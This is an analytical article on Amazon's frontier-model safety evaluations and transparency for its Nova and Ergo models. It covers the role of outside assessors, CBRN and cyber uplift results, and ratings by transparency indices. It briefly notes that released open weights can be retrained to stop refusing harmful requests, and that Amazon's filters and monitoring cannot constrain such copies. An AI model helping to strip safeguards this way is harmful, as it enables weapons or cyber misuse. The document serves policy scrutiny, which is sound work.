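Amazon calls Nemesys and METR "independent auditors". For Premier, it says it sent them prompts, the model's answers, transcripts and logs. METR therefore mostly judged tests that Amazon had chosen and run. METR had also advised Amazon on the framework used in the assessment. Small nonprofits commonly work with large companies this way, but an auditor usually decides for itself what to examine. No outside reviewer assessed the cyber results.

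Amazon paraphrases METR's findings on Premier, but for Nova 2 Lite it prints a statement in METR's own words. METR wrote that Nova 2 Lite did not cross the threshold for automated AI R&D, and that it based this conclusion primarily on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores that Amazon had shared. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, which happens when testers fail to draw out a model's real ability. This information also helped METR put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its release. A model that speeds up AI research could do so inside the company long before launch, and the framework's rule on deployment would not apply to that period.

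METR says on its website that it has worked with Amazon and four other companies to pilot frontier risk assessments, and that these companies also provided access to models. It does not say there whether it used that access to test Nova.

In the introduction to the Nova 2 Lite evaluation, Amazon writes that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's statement covers only one of the three thresholds and contains no opinion on release.

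### Nova 2

With Nova 2, Amazon again published its conclusions at launch and the figures later. In the report of December 2, 2025, Amazon names much the same benchmarks and reviewers as for Premier and places Nova 2 below all three thresholds, again without scores. The report covers Lite, Pro and Omni, but only Lite and Pro went to outside assessors. The wording on CBRN weapons is more cautious than it was for Premier: "While we continue our assessments, current evaluations" put Nova 2 below the threshold. Nova 2 Lite was on general sale the same day. Continuing to test after a launch is good practice if the tests before it were sufficient, but readers can't tell from the report whether they were.

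Amazon published the figures for Nova 2 Lite eight weeks later, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The paper improves on the Premier evaluation in some ways. For the CBRN and cyber knowledge tests, Amazon reports the model's best result across its reasoning settings, which is appropriate when the aim is to measure maximum capability. Nemesys also ran a far larger study, with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the CBRN threshold overall, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological field, where help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans.

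Amazon responded to the weakness found in the study by strengthening its filters and monitoring on the relevant topics. It does not state how large the uplift was, how participants were divided between groups, or whether the new filters were in place at launch. It also credits its "existing safety systems" for the results in the other CBRN fields, which suggests that participants used the model with safeguards on. If so, the most the model could do without them remains unknown.

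The finding is hard to reconcile with the model's service card, in which AWS reported no sign of increased access to CBRN information. Amazon also ends the January paper by writing that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization", a few pages after reporting meaningful uplift in one field. Amazon may distinguish between "meaningful" and "material" uplift, but it does not explain the difference.

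Nova 2 Lite also did better on cyber tests. On Cybench, it solved four of the 40 puzzles on its own and six with guidance, while Nova Pro and Premier had each solved one on their own and three with guidance. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, but the increase is 7.5 percentage points. Nova 2 Lite solved four times as many puzzles on its own and twice as many with guidance. The numbers are small, and most of the new successes were on easy puzzles. Amazon's testers also tried the model on Hack The Box, a service that offers practice networks to attack, first letting it work alone and later using it as an assistant. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security.

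In one passage, Amazon's paper describes the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws. The framework's threshold refers to a moderately skilled actor, which makes it easier for a model to reach because such a person needs less help. The paper's final judgment uses the framework's wording, so the slip probably did not affect the result.

Amazon said it would publish further safety reports as other Nova models became generally available. Nova 2 Pro, the more capable model, was then only in preview, and the January paper contains no scores for it or for Omni.

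### Ergo

These evaluations all assume that Amazon runs the model, but anyone can download Ergo's weights. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token (a short piece of text), and comes under Amazon's own licence, which is not open-source. Amazon put the weights on Hugging Face with a model card, *Ergo*. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier" model in its launch post, so by its own description, the promise to publish evaluation information at launch applies.

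To keep that promise in a useful way, Amazon would need different evidence from what it published for Nova. People who run Ergo on their own machines do not have to use Amazon's filters, and Amazon cannot monitor what they do. Better filters and more monitoring, the fix for Nova 2 Lite's radiological uplift, would therefore not work for Ergo. Users can also retrain the model. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, quotes Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos inviting people to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products". Someone with bad intentions can therefore retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

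The framework does not discuss open weights, and several of its safeguards make little sense for them. Amazon promises to protect weights from unauthorised access, filter prompts and answers, and respond quickly when someone finds a way around the protections. It can do none of this for copies it has already released. Before release, it can still choose the training data, train the model for safety, and use methods that make the model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The relevant test is therefore a maximal capability evaluation with no filters, on versions of the model that testers have deliberately retrained to be dangerous. The Nova results cannot replace this test because they concern other models, and some of the testing was done behind filters.

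One can reasonably argue that Ergo adds little danger. On most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's launch post, it scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were already public, so an attacker would often do better with the Chinese model. The framework's thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks support this argument because they count only the help a model gives beyond existing public tools. But this means that each time a developer releases a more dangerous open model, the baseline rises, and the next release can do more harm without crossing the threshold. The argument also depends on comparing the models on dangerous tasks, which ordinary coding scores don't measure.

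SB 53 may not require Amazon to publish such a comparison. A common estimate of the computation in pretraining is six operations per active parameter for each token of text. To reach the law's limit of $10^{26}$ operations, Amazon would have had to train Ergo on about

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 55 \times 10^{9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or 300 trillion. Developers of earlier open models reported tens of trillions. The law also counts computation in later stages of training, which could be substantial for a model built to work as an agent, but Ergo probably falls below the limit. In that case Amazon's duty to publish evidence on Ergo's severe risks would come mainly from its own framework.

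## How transparent do outside assessors find Amazon?

The most detailed outside assessment of Amazon's disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and several other universities have published since 2023. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score what a company makes public about its flagship model. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Amazon scored 39 out of 100 for its flagship, Nova Premier, and ranked sixth of 13 companies.

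### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computation used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and the 36 "downstream" indicators cover usage, policies and what happens when something goes wrong. The researchers asked 23 companies for a report answering every indicator. Seven sent one, including Amazon, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources.

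Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores and add information, which raised the average total by almost ten points. Amazon, for example, first answered "No disclosure" about the stages of Premier's release. The scorers gave it the point after it explained that it had run a private test with internal and external customers for four to five weeks before the public launch.

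Amazon scored 12 on the index in 2023 and 41 in 2024, both times for models older than Nova. The 2023 score is still the lowest in the index's history. Part of the improvement may reflect a change in method, because 2024 was the first year companies could submit their own reports.

The 2025 score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones either. The average fell from 58 to just under 41, but Stanford University (2025) noted that the criteria had changed. The researchers kept nine indicators as they were, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, many of them stricter. For example, a company that could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Amazon lost only two points under the new criteria, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Amazon may have become more open, or the new criteria may have suited it better.

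| Part of the index | Points available | Amazon | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 6 | 9.2 | 34 |
| Model | 30 | 15 | 13.8 | 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | 18 | 17.8 | 33 |

Amazon's total is slightly below average even though it ranks in the top half, because a few very high scores, such as IBM's 95, pull the average up. Wan and colleagues group Amazon with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The other three averaged 78, twice Amazon's score, so a developer can sell mainly to businesses and still be much more open than Amazon. The better-known developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) all finished in the middle with Amazon. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

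### What Amazon discloses and what it withholds

The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists the criterion for each indicator alongside Amazon's answer and the scorers' decision. The table groups the main results.

| Subject | Amazon earned points for | Amazon earned no points for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Methods of acquiring and processing data; purpose of synthetic data | Names of public datasets; web crawler and how to opt out; full list of licensed sources; pay and conditions of data workers; total size; shares by language and subject |
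| Computation | Provider | Amount; training time; number of chips; energy, carbon and water; cost |
| Model | Training stages and objectives | Size and architecture; any parent model; system prompt |
| Capabilities | Skills it trained for; test scores | Code and complete prompts for repeating the tests; overlap between training data and test questions |
| Risks | Risks considered; thresholds; safeguards; names of outside testers | Results for most risks; terms of outside testing; measured effect of safeguards |
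| Use | Usage policies; ways of enforcing them; rewards for reporting security flaws | Amount of use; main customers; enforcement figures; handling of misuse incidents; whistleblower policy |

Much of the information Amazon withholds is about training, which its technical reports also describe only briefly. When asked for the size of its training data, Amazon instead gave the models' context lengths, the amount of text each model can take in at once. It named the New York Times as a source of licensed data but did not make clear whether there were others.

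Amazon keeps the basic facts about its model private, as do several other companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

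Some of Amazon's answers are useful even though they earned no point. Amazon published prompts for 12 of Premier's 16 capability tests, but the researchers required prompts for all 16 and open-source code. Amazon also stated that it does not train on what customers send through Bedrock. On nova.amazon.com, its public website for trying the models, it keeps users' conversations and may use them to develop its AI models. The researchers gave no point here because Amazon did not say whether it had trained on those conversations. The difference still matters to a business that tries Nova on the website before buying access through Bedrock.

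### A refused point on risk

Indicator 48 concerns whether a developer tests its model's risks before release and publishes the results at launch. To earn the point, the company must give precise results for most of the risks that it says it considered. Amazon had listed five groups of risk under the previous indicator:

- "frontier" risks, meaning CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research
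- safety, meaning harmful content and child sexual abuse material
- fairness
- robustness
- privacy

Amazon's first answer contained one result, from Premier's service card. On average, Nova models responded safely to more than 90% of 2,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. That average covers several Nova models, not Premier alone. Amazon then added results from its July 2025 evaluation of severe risks. These were four scores on biology and chemistry, two scores of about 0.8 on cyber tests it called proprietary, and a written description of how Premier had done at AI research. Amazon acknowledged that it had no figures to report for fairness, robustness or privacy.

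The scorers withheld the point because Amazon had covered only two of the five groups. Amazon would also have lacked a majority if they had counted the eight individual risks, since it had results for four at most. The scorers could also have objected that Amazon published the severe-risk scores only after launch, but they did not mention it.

The decision follows the rules, but the rules give companies some incentive to list fewer risks. If Amazon had listed only the first two groups, it could have earned both points with the same test results. Measured against Amazon's own list, Nova 2 Lite would do better than Premier, because AWS later published its rate of safe answers to prompts meant to elicit bias. Nova 2 Lite would then have figures for three of the five groups, though again not all at launch.

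Amazon answered "Not disclosed" when the researchers asked for risk results from before and after it applied its safeguards. Such a comparison would bear on the doubts about Amazon's severe-risk tests, because it would help show whether Premier lacked dangerous abilities or the safeguards hid them. Amazon also told the researchers that "we contract and pay external evaluators", and named ActiveFence, Innodata, the Gomes Group, Nemesys, Deloitte and METR, but gave no amounts. The scorers credited Amazon under one indicator for naming the testers, but refused it a point under another because it had not disclosed the terms of the work, such as whether it could stop a tester from publishing. Readers of Amazon's posts about "independent" evaluations should know about the payments, though payment doesn't make a finding wrong.

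### What the points do not measure

A high total is not evidence that a model is safe, because a company earns the point for many indicators by describing what it does, whether or not the practice is good. Amazon earned a point for stating that it did not coordinate evaluations with any government body. It would have earned the same point for disclosing that it had worked closely with a government institute.

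Other indicators require more than disclosure. Amazon stated plainly that it did not release Premier's weights or let third parties see the training data, and it received no points for either answer. A low total can therefore reflect business choices as well as secrecy. Ergo would earn the point for open weights.

The scores also depend on what companies report about themselves. Amazon earned a point for stating that it gave nobody specialised access to Nova, a category that includes early access. It earned another for describing the private test in which external customers used Premier before launch. The two answers are hard to reconcile, but Amazon kept both points.

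Amazon received one of its points for having a process through which outsiders can report flaws. However, participants in its reward programme agree not to share their findings with anyone else, so a researcher who found a serious flaw in Nova through the programme could not warn other customers without breaking the agreement. Amazon also has no public policy on whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith.

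Amazon discloses very little about harm from its models after release. It publishes no figures on how often it enforces its usage rules and no procedure for disclosing misuse incidents. This weakness is common among model providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a study of 13 providers, including Amazon, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The study found that public information about how people use AI had improved, but that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents was still unknown.

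Amazon rarely gives a reason for withholding information, and usually answers that it "does not disclose this information publicly". A reason could sometimes have earned a point. The researchers accept, for example, that a contract may forbid a company to reveal what it pays for licensed data. They also make exceptions for developers that cannot get energy figures from their cloud provider, but Amazon trained Nova on its own cloud. Commercial secrecy could plausibly explain why Amazon withholds details of data and computation, which could help competitors, but it is a much weaker reason for not disclosing whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

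### The EU training-data summary

The EU's AI Act now requires some of the information that Amazon left out of its reports. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, as the Nova 2 models can) on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training content. The summary must follow an official template with separate sections for public datasets, private sources, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

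The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has two entries for the same model page. In an undated entry headed "Amazon Nova 2", probably the earlier of the two, the lab reports that it could not find a summary from Amazon. In the other, the lab assesses the summary for Nova 2 Lite that AWS published with the model's service card. The July 2026 update came almost eight months after the model's launch, but its date does not show when the first version appeared.

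The lab graded the summary on August 4, 2026. It checked whether each section was clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and easy to understand, and combined the results into scores for transparency and usefulness.

| Section | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 88% | 84% |
| General information | 82% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 51% | 44% |
| Private sources | 78% | 100% |
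| Crawled data | 77% | 40% |
| User data | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 78% | 59% |
| Data processing | 80% | 79% |
| Overall | 72% (C+) | 62% (C+) |

The summary improves on the technical reports mainly because AWS had to address each kind of data separately. The family report does not mention crawled or user data by name. But the lab found many of the summary's descriptions too general to meet the template's standard. It criticised the missing list of large public datasets and the section on user data, which scored zero for both clarity and ease of understanding.

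The Stanford-led researchers had used different criteria to assess a different model, Premier, and found the same two weaknesses in Amazon's answers. The gaps are therefore unlikely to result from either scoring system alone. The lab graded how well AWS documented the data, not whether Amazon had the right to use it.

### Ratings of the safety framework

Fewer assessors have rated Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers eight companies but not Amazon. METR's comparison of safety policies lists Amazon's framework among nine that set capability thresholds, but gives no scores. Before the framework existed, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, published a rapid review of companies' safety policies and gave Amazon's policy at the time 58%. The reviewers praised the physical security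 of Amazon's data centres but marked it down for not committing to outside audits.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives the most detailed rating. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, and even a framework that combined the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would reach only 54%.

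Amazon averaged 11% for identifying risks, 16% for analysing them, 23% for reducing them and 21% for governance. Within these categories, it scored 74% for measures to stop people from stealing a model, the highest of the 12 companies, which fits its long experience of running data centres. It scored 75% for explaining how it decides whether to launch. But it scored zero for checking that its safeguards keep working, for specifying how often it will test a model, and for involving its internal auditors.

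Stelling and colleagues assess only what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. A company can earn credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful, so the score does not show whether Amazon was right to require such an extreme level of ability before a model crosses its CBRN threshold.

Amazon's high score for protection against theft matters little for Ergo. One of its zeros matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. Amazon received that zero because the framework does not explain how its tests account for improvements people make to a model after its original training.
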